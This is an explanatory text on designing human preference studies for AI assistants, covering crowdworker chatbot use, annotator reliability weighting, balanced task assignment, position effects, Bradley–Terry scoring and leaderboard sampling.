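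Only 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, which is another risk for small panels. Five workers drawn at random from this group would include at least one of that 5% about 23% of the time, and that person might supply a fifth of the judgments. Among 900 people giving one judgment each, such workers would have much less influence.

Suspected chatbot use can vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2025 and suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using a chatbot. They could not confirm these cases, and some people who admitted using a chatbot may have clicked carelessly.

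Their results also cast doubt on using completion time to detect chatbot use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers and found that 44% had seen chatbot use in their crowdsourced data, and that unusually fast completion was one of the two most common signs they looked for. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users were no faster than the others, and their median time was longer (607 seconds against 372). A comprehension question worked better, with 67% of suspected users answering correctly compared with 91% of the rest. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but 29% of answers were then irrelevant or nearly empty. Annotators who only click have no reason to paste, so a preference study needs at least one open question to use the copying signals.

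Estimates of how many participants are fully automated conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged at most 1% on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where it flagged 11% to 16%. It found that differences in quality between human participants were a much larger problem. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that on seven platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

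Both detectors have weaknesses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the first study's detector caught all 125 automated surveys in a trial and flagged none of 124 human ones. Prolific built the detector, paid for the study and employs its lead author. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the detector. In the second study, people tested in person may have paid more attention than hurried online participants, so some of the online participants who failed may have been human. The low estimate fits better with the ChatGPT histories, but those came from people with real accounts and could not reveal automated accounts. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that automated agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, so pairs with an obvious answer may catch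 bored people but miss a capable agent.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

An analyst can give less weight to annotators who seem unreliable instead of excluding them. The classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that every item has one true answer. It starts from the majority answers, estimates how often each annotator gets them right, recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate annotators, and repeats until nothing changes. With two possible answers and equally likely errors in both directions, someone who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%, so one accurate annotator outvotes five weak ones. The weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below that.

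Crowd-BT applies the idea to rankings. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, give its formula. If w is the Bradley–Terry probability that B beats A, annotator k picks B with probability

ηₖw + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − w)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the common ranking, one with η = ½ guesses, and one with η = 0 reverses it. This works well when reversed answers come from confused or malicious people. But suppose B writes longer answers, 55% of users always prefer long ones and 45% always prefer short ones. Given several votes from each user, the model can fit the data almost perfectly by setting η near 1 for the majority, η near 0 for the minority and w near 1. It then counts each minority vote for A as evidence for B, so a 55% win rate becomes near-certainty that B is better. Bugakova and colleagues themselves point out that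 people with minority preferences are neither spammers nor malicious.

Their own model, factorBT, assumes that each annotator sometimes judges the outputs and sometimes reacts to irrelevant features that the analyst has listed, such as position on the screen or background design. Crowd-BT would treat a person with a strong position bias as a guesser and get no information from that person's votes, whereas factorBT can still use the unbiased ones. The analyst must decide which features are irrelevant, though, and listing length would remove the genuine preferences of people who like long answers.

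Reliability weights therefore work best for questions with a right answer, such as which of two programs runs correctly. Estimating them also takes many judgments per person, so a study that collects only one from each user can't do it. When measuring a win rate, the company should exclude people for getting obvious pairs wrong or contradicting themselves on clear ones, under rules it sets before seeing the votes. Removing whoever disagrees with the majority would also exclude people with unusual tastes who can pass both checks.

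## Assigning tasks so that every item is rated equally often

Once the company has chosen how many requests, ratings and annotators to use, it has to decide which annotators judge which requests. Suppose it wants three ratings on each of 300 requests, because it needs a majority view on each one as well as a win rate, and has hired 30 people to give 30 judgments each. That provides the 900 judgments it needs (300 × 3 = 30 × 30), but some ways of assigning them would leave some requests with no ratings.

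Researchers who call an assignment balanced may mean any of five things:

| What the assignment equalises | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| Ratings per item | Some requests have too little data and others more than they need |
| Tasks per annotator | The tastes of a few busy people dominate the win rate |
| How often each annotator sees each system or pair of systems | A system does well because annotators who favour it happened to judge it |
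| Left and right positions | A habit of picking one side looks like a preference for a system |
| Place in the session | Tiredness, practice or the preceding task affects the same requests for everyone |

Theorists often assume that every person does the same number of tasks and every task goes to the same number of people, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) do in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. In a real study, the researchers have to arrange this.

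### What random assignment costs

The simplest program assigns each judgment to a randomly chosen request. If requests receive three ratings on average, the number of ratings per request roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability that a request receives exactly k ratings is about e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k!.

| Ratings received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 5% | 15% | 22% | 22% | 17% | 18% |

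About 15 of the 300 requests (5%) get no rating, and about 60 (20%) get at most one, which is too few for a majority vote or a measure of agreement. Another 55 get five or more. Preventing people from seeing the same request twice helps only a little. If each of the 30 annotators judges 30 different requests chosen at random, 4% of requests still get no rating and 18% get at most one.

The win rate also becomes less precise. If every request is to count equally, the company averages the votes on each request and then averages across requests. Within-item noise enters as σ²/K, so what matters is the mean of 1/K. This is 0.33 when every request has three ratings but 0.43 for the 285 requests that random assignment reaches, because a single vote is such a noisy estimate. With the earlier variances (τ² = 0.05 and σ² = 0.1975), the standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points and the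 power drops from 72% to 63%. A balanced study would achieve the same precision with about 730 judgments, so random assignment wastes almost a fifth of the budget. (These figures leave out differences between annotators, which would lower the power of both plans.)

Counting every judgment equally instead recovers some of the lost power, bringing it to 66%. However, requests with many ratings then influence the result more than requests with few.

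Random assignment lowers statistical power even when the company wants only one rating per request. If the company assigns 900 judgments at random across 900 requests, 37% of the requests get none and some get several. Power falls from 85% to 79%, the same as with two ratings on each of 450 requests. The company can avoid this loss at no extra cost by removing each request from the pool once someone has judged it.

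### A rotation for 300 requests and 30 annotators

To get three ratings per request, the company can write out the assignment in advance. It shuffles the 300 requests, divides them into 30 numbered blocks of ten, and numbers the annotators from 1 to 30 at random. Annotator j judges blocks j, j + 1 and j + 3, with block numbers starting again at 1 after 30.

| Annotator | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
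| 2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 |
| … | … |
| 28 | 28, 29, 1 |
| 29 | 29, 30, 2 |
| 30 | 30, 1, 3 |

Each annotator gets three blocks, or 30 tasks. Three annotators rate every block, so each request gets three ratings. Block 1, for instance, goes to annotators 1, 30 and 28.

Any two annotators share at most one block. Annotator j takes blocks j, j + 1 and j + 3, and the gaps between 0, 1 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3, each occurring only once. Two annotators therefore share one block if their numbers are one, two or three apart around the circle, and none otherwise. If annotator j took blocks j, j + 1 and j + 2 instead, the gap of 1 would occur twice, and neighbours would share two blocks.

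The same method works for other numbers of ratings, as long as all the gaps differ. With 30 blocks, the company could use the offsets 0, 1, 4 and 6 for four ratings per request, or 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11 for five.

Riley and colleagues used a rotation for their English–German translations. Each of seven translators rated three consecutive groups of documents out of seven, so three translators rated each group. Neighbours in the rotation shared two groups, while other pairs shared one or none. If the translators had rated groups at offsets 0, 1 and 3 instead of consecutive ones, every pair would have shared exactly one group. For English–Chinese, three translators rated half of the documents and three others rated the other half, so the two trios had no documents in common.

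The company could also copy the Chinese arrangement by forming ten separate panels of three people, with all three members of a panel judging the same 30 requests. For the win rate alone, the panels would be as good as the rotation, because the design effect doesn't depend on who overlaps with whom.

The rotation is better for examining the annotators. In it, 90 pairs of people judge ten requests in common, whereas the panels yield 30 pairs with 30 requests each. The rotation also links all the annotators in a chain of shared requests. If an isolated panel agrees less than the others, the company can't easily tell whether its members were careless or the outputs they compared were more closely matched. The rotation also limits the harm when people leave. Two dropouts from the same panel would leave 30 requests with a single rating, but two dropouts from the rotation would leave at most ten.

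### Left and right, early and late

An annotator's choice can depend on where or when an output appears. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, mentions an old example from experiments on small electric shocks, where the first shock could strongly change a person's response to the second. A 1977 statistical model treats such an effect like home advantage in sport, multiplying an option's odds of winning by a constant when it is in the favoured position.

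Suppose appearing on the left doubles an output's odds of being chosen. If users would choose B 55% of the time without this effect, they choose it 71% of the time when it is on the left and 38% when it is on the right. A study that always showed B on the right would wrongly suggest that users clearly prefer A. If B appears equally often on each side, its win rate is 54.4%. Balancing the positions therefore prevents the wrong conclusion, but B's measured lead is still smaller than its true lead, and with a simple test the company needs up to a quarter more judgments for the same power.

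Choosing at random which output appears on the left for each judgment is usually enough. With 900 judgments, B's share of left-hand positions will typically be within 2 percentage points of one half, which shifts the win rate by about half a point even when the position effect is this strong. With only 30 judgments from one person, random imbalance typically shifts that person's win rate for B by 3 points, so exact balance is worthwhile if the company wants to compare annotators.

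The rotation makes exact balance easy if each annotator works through the three blocks in the order listed. Every block then comes first in one person's session, second in another's and third in another's. The company numbers the ten requests in each block at random and places B on the left as follows:

| When the annotator reaches the block | Requests with B on the left |
|---|---|
| First | 1 to 5 |
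| Second | 6 to 10 |
| Third | 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 |

B appears on the left in half of each annotator's 30 tasks and in half of each block's tasks across its three annotators. Each request gets three ratings, which can't be split evenly, so B appears on the left in one or two of them.

Every block also appears early, midway and late, so tiredness doesn't always affect the same requests. When annotators compare two outputs, tiredness mostly adds noise, because both are on the screen together. It is a greater risk when annotators score one output at a time, because a system whose outputs always come last may get harsher or more careless scores.

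A rating can also depend on the task that came before it. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, asked three language models to accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also accepted less often after an acceptance, and each of Claude's decisions depended on the three before it.

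A Williams Latin square balances such carry-over effects. For four tasks it needs four people:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 4 | Task 3 |
| 2 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 1 | Task 4 |
| 3 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 2 | Task 1 |
| 4 | Task 4 | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 2 |

In a balanced Latin square, each task appears once in every position and directly follows every other task exactly once. Li and Ding showed mathematically that, in their model of an AI judge, such a square can make the best item easier to find when the leading items are close. Random shuffling also finds the best item if there are enough batches.

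The company has little reason to use a Williams square. A square for 30 tasks requires 30 people who all judge the same 30 requests, and the company has only three people per request. In addition, Li and Ding's evidence comes from AI judges that scored one proposal after another in a shared conversation. People who compare two outputs can judge each against the other, so the previous task probably affects them less. Shuffling the requests within each block, separately for each person, should be enough.

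### Letting the same people judge competing systems

Annotators differ in strictness and taste, so a system can gain an advantage from the people who happen to judge it. Riley and colleagues measured how much this matters when people score one translation at a time. They simulated studies with three ways of handing out the work:

- In ungrouped studies, any translator could receive any output, so a lenient translator might rate most of one system's work.
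- In system-balanced studies, each translator rated equally many outputs from every system, but possibly for different documents.
- In side-by-side studies, the same translator rated every system's version of a document.

Giving each translator every version of a document made the rankings far more repeatable. For English–German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. System balance also helped a lot, though generally less. It cancels a translator's overall leniency, but if a translator dislikes one style in a particular kind of document, that would still affect whichever systems they happened to rate on such documents.

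When outputs had not been grouped, the researchers could partly correct for this afterwards by subtracting each translator's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation of that translator's scores. For English–Chinese, this could make ungrouped studies as good as side-by-side ones. A preference study of two versions has no equivalent correction, because an annotator's average vote is what the company wants to measure.

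Showing two outputs on one screen already groups them as tightly as possible, so a study of only A and B gets this benefit automatically. With a third version, differences in taste between raters can again distort the results. Suppose five people compare A with B, and five others compare A with C. If personal win rates have a standard deviation of 11 points, as in the earlier example, the two panels' average win rates will typically differ by about 7 points because of taste alone. C could easily appear to beat A more often than B does, even if users like B and C equally. Having the same people judge both pairs cancels out any taste that affects both comparisons alike, such as a liking for A's short answers.

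With many systems, nobody can judge every pair. Seven systems form 21 pairs, and an annotator who sees outputs from all seven has a lot to read and remember. A balanced incomplete block design gives each annotator only some of the systems but treats all systems and all pairs alike. With seven systems, it can use these seven triples:

1-2-4, 2-3-5, 3-4-6, 4-5-7, 5-6-1, 6-7-2, 7-1-3

Each annotator compares the three pairs within one triple of systems. Every system appears in three triples and every pair of systems in exactly one, so seven people cover all 21 pairs. The triples follow the same rule as the company's blocks (j, j + 1 and j + 3), with the numbering now wrapping around after seven. Repeating the design 50 times with new prompts and new people gives 50 judgments per pair from 350 annotators.

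In general, suppose there are v systems and b groups, each group contains s of the systems, each system appears in r groups, and each pair of systems appears together in λ groups. A balanced design must satisfy two equations:

b × s = v × r

r × (s − 1) = λ × (v − 1)

The first equation counts the places in the groups in two ways. The second does the same for one system's pairings with other systems. The system appears with s − 1 others in each of its r groups, and it must appear with each of the v − 1 other systems λ times. For the seven triples, the equations become 7 × 3 = 7 × 3 and 3 × 2 = 1 × 6.

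All five quantities must be whole numbers, which rules out many convenient sizes. With six systems in triples, λ = 1 would require each system to appear in two and a half triples, so the smallest possible design has ten triples and shows each pair twice. With eight systems, the smallest design contains all 56 possible triples. A design may not exist even when the numbers satisfy the equations, so a researcher should look up the design in a published table or check its pair counts directly.

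Near-balance is often good enough and much more flexible than exact balance. *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (Norem, Rice and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which security staff would each review eight of 11 software tools. Exact balance would have required a multiple of 55 people, and the researchers planned for 59. They wrote a program that assigns tools to one person at a time. For every possible set of eight tools, it adds up how often each pair in the set has already been assigned together, then gives the next person the set with the lowest total, breaking ties at random.

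The researchers ran the program 100 times and kept the best assignment. Of the 55 pairs of tools, 41 occurred 30 times each, and the rest occurred 29 or 31 times. Only 19 people took part, but their sets were also close to balanced because the program keeps the counts nearly equal at every step. A fixed design stopped partway through might have been less balanced.

### When equal workloads matter

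Riley and colleagues also tested whether translators should do equal shares of the work. Rankings were most repeatable with equal workloads for English–German, but with very unequal workloads for English–Chinese.

Riley and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of agreement described earlier. The Chinese translators disagreed a lot about single documents but little about the overall ranking, so anyone who rated many documents reached much the same one. With equal workloads, each translator rated fewer documents, so noise in the individual ratings had more effect. The researchers still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise.

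The way they simulated studies may also have favoured unequal workloads in Chinese. They compared only studies that used the same documents. In the most unequal studies, one translator rated nearly all the documents in each half of the data, and only three translators were available for each half. Two such studies would therefore have the same two main translators about one time in nine, and would then share almost all their ratings. Studies with equal workloads also shared ratings, but hardly ever all of them. A ranking that rests on two translators can be repeatable in this sense even if a third translator would disagree with it.

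In a simulation in Ferrara's thesis, the recovered ranking matched the true one about equally well whether comparisons were divided evenly or unevenly among evaluators. Fifty simulated evaluators made a total of 5,000 comparisons between 100 items. The split ranged from 100 comparisons each to five each for half the evaluators and 195 each for the other half, with two milder splits in between.

But the ranking method in this simulation estimates each evaluator's bias towards one of two groups of items and corrects for it. The correction is poor for an evaluator with five comparisons, but that evaluator has little influence on the ranking anyway. Raw win rates don't correct for this bias. If judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 5,000 comparisons are worth about 840 independent ones with equal workloads and only 480 in the extreme version. Weighting evaluators optimally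 raises the 480 to about 560, which is still a third less than with equal workloads.

Ferrara found it slightly better to have fewer evaluators who each make more comparisons, contrary to the usual advice for estimating a win rate, because the method has to estimate each person's bias, and that is easier with more comparisons per person. The correction works in the simulation because the evaluators have exactly the kind of bias the method assumes.

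Unequal workloads do more harm when the people who do the most work have different tastes from the rest. Suppose half the annotators prefer B 45% of the time and the other half 65%, for an average of 55%. If the first group reads faster and does twice as many tasks, B's pooled win rate is 51.7%. Collecting more judgments from the same people won't correct this error, but capping the number of tasks per person will if nearly everyone reaches the cap.

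Equal workloads therefore matter most when the company wants to know what users in general prefer and simply counts annotators' votes. They matter less if it has chosen a small panel to set a standard, or if a statistical model accounts for differences between annotators. They matter least if annotators hardly differ.

### Assigning tasks while people come and go

A written assignment works well for 30 people whom the company employs. Online, some people never start, some leave after ten tasks and many arrive at the same moment. A server can keep the ratings balanced under these conditions by following a few rules:

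1. When a person asks for a task, exclude the requests that this person has already judged and those that have all their ratings.
2. Among the remaining requests, choose one with the lowest number of ratings, counting both finished ratings and those that other people are working on. Break ties at random.
3. Reserve the chosen request for a limited time.
4. If the person submits an answer, record it. If the person leaves or the time runs out, cancel the reservation so that somebody else can receive the request.
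5. Stop giving tasks to anyone who has reached the workload cap.

When assigning tasks, it is easy to forget to count ratings that have been assigned but not finished. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (Yasuda and Toda, 2024) describes the resulting problem. Listeners compared pairs of systems that generate speech, and the server always chose the pair with the least certain result. If three listeners join at the same time, the server gives all three the same pair, because no answer has come back yet to change its estimate. That pair gets three judgments when two would have been enough, and two other pairs get none.

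The remedy was to raise a pair's count when the server sends the pair out instead of when the answer arrives. Yasuda and Toda used this method to collect 24,960 judgments of 27 singing-voice systems from 321 listeners. They deliberately gave close pairs more judgments than clear ones, but the same counting rule works when every item should get the same number. They did not run a comparison without the remedy, so its practical benefit is unknown.

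A server that counts only finished ratings can collect many more than it needs. If the company's 30 annotators all start at once and the server breaks ties by request number, all 30 get request 1, which needs only three ratings. Breaking ties at random largely solves the problem at the start, but not at the end. If 30 people are active when only five requests still need one rating each, the server will give each person one of those five requests, and the company will pay for 25 unnecessary judgments.

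Researchers can also limit how many people work at the same time. *Crowdsourcing Integration*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes a setting that pauses a study on the recruitment platform Prolific when too many people are active. In the example, recruitment stops when more than 30 people are active and resumes when the number drops to six, or 20% of the limit.

Reservations need a time limit. In Label Studio, another annotation tool, the default is one day, which is also the maximum. HumanSignal's *Project settings* warns that people who open many tasks in search of easy ones can lock them and leave colleagues with nothing to do. A limit that is too short can instead let too many people work on the same task. If a task takes 15 minutes and the reservation lasts 10, a third person can start a task that two people are still working on. HumanSignal recommends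 a limit slightly above the longest time a task should take.

Even then, the tool doesn't guarantee exact counts by default. HumanSignal's *Extra annotations created in tasks* explains that someone can leave a draft and submit it after the tool has given the same task to somebody else. A strict setting blocks ratings above the limit, but the late annotator gets an error message instead of credit for finished work. For a preference study, it is usually better to accept a few extra ratings than to reject finished work.

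If a study ends early, the order in which the tool served tasks determines how evenly the items have been rated. Label Studio can order tasks by number, at random or by a model's uncertainty, but it has no setting for serving the least-rated task first. Potato's *Task Assignment* lists such an option, although random order is the default. Suppose the company runs out of money after 600 of its 900 judgments. Serving the least-rated request first would leave every request with two ratings. Choosing at random among requests with fewer than three ratings would leave about 125 requests with all three and 29 with none. Serving requests by number would leave the last 100 or so unrated, and these would be the most recent ones if the requests are numbered by date.

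Some settings quietly change which items get ratings:

- If Label Studio needs only one rating per task and the researcher chooses to ignore skipped tasks, the tool marks a skipped task as completed. People probably skip long or confusing outputs most often, so the study loses these while its progress bar reaches 100%. Another setting passes skipped tasks to someone else.
- Both tools can send extra annotators to items on which people disagree. This helps to settle individual labels but can distort a win rate. Suppose 95% of users prefer B on half the requests and 15% do on the other half. Two votes per request give B 55% on average, but adding a third vote wherever the first two differ reduces the pooled figure to 53.5%, because disagreement is more common on the requests that A wins. The win rate should use only the first two votes.
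- Label Studio ignores the limit on ratings for tasks with known answers, which it can use to test annotators. Pairs included as attention checks should stay out of the win rate anyway.

The recruitment platform Prolific doesn't randomly assign people to conditions, and warns that researchers who use a separate study or link for each condition may get uneven groups because people start at similar times. Its *Taskflow* feature lets a researcher set a target number of people for each of many links within one study. To run the rotation, the company could put each annotator's list of 30 requests behind its own link and ask for one person per link. When Prolific screens somebody out, it opens a replacement place, so a link with a target of ten and three exclusions can admit up to 13 people without exceeding its target for completed work.

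According to Prolific's *Why do I have more participants than requested?*, a submission that the participant returns or that times out doesn't count towards the total, and the platform recruits a replacement. If the researcher later approves the original submission too, the study ends up with more people than planned. The first person's answers also stay in the company's own records, so if they judged 20 requests before leaving and the replacement starts the list again, those 20 requests get four ratings.

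By default, Potato keeps finished judgments and returns only unfinished tasks to the pool. Researchers can instead set it to keep partial work from people who ran out of time but discard everything from people who failed quality checks and make the requests assigned to them available again. The company should set these rules, like its other exclusion rules, before it sees any votes.

The time limits of the two systems also have to match. If Prolific replaces a person after one hour but the annotation tool holds that person's tasks for a day, the replacement may have nothing to judge. If the tool releases the tasks after 20 minutes, someone else will repeat them while the first person is still working. Setting the tool's limit to just over an hour would prevent repeated work, but a replacement who arrives immediately might have to wait a few minutes.

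Reissuing abandoned tasks restores the number of ratings, but the opinions of the people who left are still missing. If B writes longer answers, people who dislike reading them may be the most likely to give up. Suppose 10% of users would abandon the study, and only 30% of their votes would have gone to B. The measured win rate would then be about 58% instead of 55%, even though every request had three ratings. Shorter sessions reduce this risk, and the company can check for it by comparing the votes people cast before leaving with the votes of those who finished.

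## Choosing which systems and prompts to compare

Suppose the company now has six versions of its assistant, A to F, which users like about equally. It can pay for 1,500 comparisons, each one judgment by a new user on a new request. Six versions form 15 pairs, and the company must decide how many comparisons to give each pair. It could also leave some pairs out and infer their results from the others, but this requires a statistical model that puts all six versions on one scale.

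### One score for each system

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a score, θ, and assumes that B's win rate against A depends only on the difference between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_B − θ_A))

The difference is therefore the log-odds of the win rate, ln(p / (1 − p)). A difference of 0 means a 50% win rate, 0.20 means 55%, and 1 means 73%. Many leaderboards use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A 55% win rate is a lead of 35 points.

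The model can predict the result of a pair that nobody has compared by multiplying the odds from linked pairs. If B beats A 55% of the time (odds of 1.22) and C beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), C should beat A with odds of 1.83, or 65% of the time.

A program fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. At those scores, every system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If B has won 270 of its 500 comparisons and the current scores predict 255, B's score has to rise. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one score by convention. Chatbot Arena fixed a Mixtral model's score at 1,114 and counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

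The comparisons must also link all the systems. In a comparison graph, each system is a dot, and a line joins any two systems that users have compared. If lines connect A, B and C, and others connect D, E and F, but none runs between the two groups, adding 1 to every score in the second group changes none of the model's predictions for the pairs users compared. The votes then can't show which group is better. A single line between the groups is enough to connect them, but every comparison across the groups then depends on the votes for that one pair. *RSI Arena* (2026), a live contest between language models, opened a second arena for its next stage with only one reference model in both, so any ranking across the two stages depends on the votes involving that model.

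### Three ways to spend 1,500 comparisons

Each comparison of two systems adds p(1 − p) to the information about the difference between their scores, where p is the probability that one is preferred to the other (derived in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, 2026). For nearly equal systems this is about ¼, so 100 comparisons add about 25. The standard error of the difference is one divided by the square root of the information, or about 0.2 here.

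If the company gives all 15 pairs 100 comparisons each, it also learns how A compares with B from their results against C, D, E and F. Each of these four systems provides an indirect estimate that combines the results of two pairs, so it has twice the variance of the direct estimate and half the information, 12.5 units. The total is 25 + 4 × 12.5 = 75 units, and the standard error falls to 0.115. The company would need 300 direct comparisons of A and B to reach the same standard error.

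Instead, the company could compare each of the five other versions only with A, 300 times each. B and C are then compared only through A, so the variances of the two links add, and the standard error between B and C is √(2/75) = 0.163. Or the company could compare A with B, B with C, and so on down to F, again 300 times each. A and F are then five links apart, so the standard error between them is √(5/75) = 0.258.

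| Plan | Comparisons per pair used | Standard error, best-measured pair | Standard error, worst-measured pair | Win rate detectable in the worst-measured pair (90% power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 100 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 59% |
| Five versions against A | 300 | 0.115 | 0.163 | 63% |
| Ring (a chain with its ends joined) | 250 | 0.115 | 0.155 | 62% |
| Chain | 300 | 0.115 | 0.258 | 70% |

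Comparing everything with A doesn't improve the comparisons with A, which have a standard error of 0.115 under either plan. If the company only wants to know how each new version compares with A, a mixture is better. With 188 comparisons for each pair that includes A and 56 for each other pair, the standard error of the comparisons with A falls to 0.105.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved how the graph of compared pairs limits accuracy when researchers choose the pairs in advance. Their results cover the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's model and similar ones. With d systems and n comparisons, the worst-case total squared error of the scores shrinks no faster than d²/n. Comparing all pairs achieves this rate, as does comparing every system with one baseline. For a chain, a ring, or two fully compared groups joined by a single pair,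 the error grows at least as fast as d³/n.

These rates ignore constant factors, which affect how many comparisons a study must pay for. The baseline plan has the best possible rate, but its variance for the estimated difference between two non-baseline systems is twice that of an even plan, which splits the comparisons equally among all pairs. The chain falls further behind the even plan as systems are added. With six systems, its variance for the difference between the two end systems is five times that of the even plan, and with 30 systems it is 29 times.

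A large study doesn't need to use every pair. Shah and colleagues also found the best rate for graphs in which each system is compared with only a few others but short paths connect them all. The number of comparisons needed also grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Under the even plan, the standard error is 2√((d − 1)/n), so 12 systems need 3,300 comparisons to match the precision that six get from 1,500, although the number of pairs rises from 15 to 66. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that when pairs are random, the number of comparisons needed to label N things equally well grows roughly as N log N rather than N².

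### When one scale does not fit

Using comparisons of some pairs to estimate others assumes that one score per system is enough. Suppose the company receives three equally common kinds of request. From best to worst, users rank the versions A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two-thirds of requests, B beats C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. These overall preferences form a cycle, even though no user has been inconsistent. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three versions the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, instead of the actual two-thirds for one version and one-third for the other.

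If some pairs are compared more often than others, the model produces a ranking. When 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% go to each of the other pairs, the fitted order is A, C, B. When 80% are between B and C instead, the fitted order is B, A, C. Collecting more votes in the same proportions makes the company more certain of the order, even though the order results from how it sampled the pairs.

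Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, describe this problem and use a standard correction, weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the program would pick that pair. A vote on a pair with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times, a vote on a pair with a 10% chance counts 10 times, and the three scores become equal again. The weighted scores still don't describe a circle, but they form the best single scale for an even mix of pairs, however the company collected the votes. The weighting makes the scores less precise, because the few votes on a rare pair now count as much as the many votes on a common one.

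The even plan lets the company check whether a single scale of scores fits the win rates. Six scores have five independent differences, while 15 pairs give 15 win rates, which leaves ten independent checks on the model. A pair with 100 comparisons has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a 67% win rate where the model predicts 50% would stand out. The baseline plan and the chain contain no closed loops, so the model always fits them perfectly and the company could not detect a circular preference, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

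The mix of requests can also change while votes are coming in. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models on two tasks, with most votes on the first task at the start and on the second later. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring one model halfway through completely changed the final order of the four. The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The company can avoid the problem by testing all six versions over the same period.

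### Choosing pairs as votes come in

The company doesn't have to fix the number of comparisons per pair in advance. A program can use the results so far to choose the next pair, usually for one of two reasons.

Lopsided comparisons provide little information. When one system wins 90% of the time, a comparison provides 0.09 units of information, instead of the 0.25 it provides when the systems are evenly matched. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* uses this measure to choose pairs, either to minimise the average variance of the scores (A-optimality) or to shrink the region that contains all the scores jointly (D-optimality). Its method gave more reliable results than existing ones on simulated and real data. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), the mechanism that Chatbot Arena published also favours pairs that should reduce the uncertainty in the scores. With the company's six versions,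 a rule like this would treat all pairs about equally, because every comparison provides close to 0.25 units. It helps more when some systems are much better than others.

The other reason is that some positions in the ranking matter more. Suppose three versions are clearly behind after 40 comparisons per pair, or 600 in all. If the company uses the other 900 on the three pairs among the leaders, the standard error between two leaders falls to about 0.085. An even split would need about 2,800 comparisons in total to reach that. The company should drop only versions that are far behind, since the standard error after 600 comparisons is still 0.18, or about 4.6 percentage points. *RSI Arena* similarly drew pairs evenly at first, then favoured models with close ratings, and in its second stage gave half the comparisons to the models ranked third to fifth.

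Adaptive selection compares some pairs more often than others, so the weights become important, but they work only if every pair always has some chance of selection. Sargent and colleagues prove that, under realistic conditions, the share of comparisons chosen at random must not shrink to zero. *UI-Bench* (2025), in which experts compare apps made by AI tools, does not meet this requirement. Each expert first sees all 30 prompts once, which guarantees coverage. But for every comparison, the program scores all possible pairs of tools on balance, novelty, uncertainty and closeness, and always picks the pair with the highest score. Every other pair has zero probability of selection at that moment, so weighting can't correct for the missing votes. Drawing one comparison in five at random and logging the selection probabilities would have kept weighting possible with little downside.

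### Unequal sampling and fragile ranks

Public leaderboards sample models very unequally. Singh and colleagues found that between January and March 2025, a single Google model and a single OpenAI model each appeared in as many as 34% of a day's Chatbot Arena comparisons. The maximum was 22% for an xAI model, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. (Some of the researchers had entered models of their own.) A new model needs many votes quickly, so a high share on one day doesn't prove favouritism, but the researchers found that the shares often didn't follow the leaderboard's stated policy. Extra votes make the favoured models' scores more precise, and they also shift the ranking if a single scale doesn't fit all the models. The researchers want Arena to return to its published rule for choosing pairs, which would treat companies more alike but still give models unequal numbers of comparisons. The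 Chatbot Arena fit that Huang and colleagues describe has no weights to correct for this.

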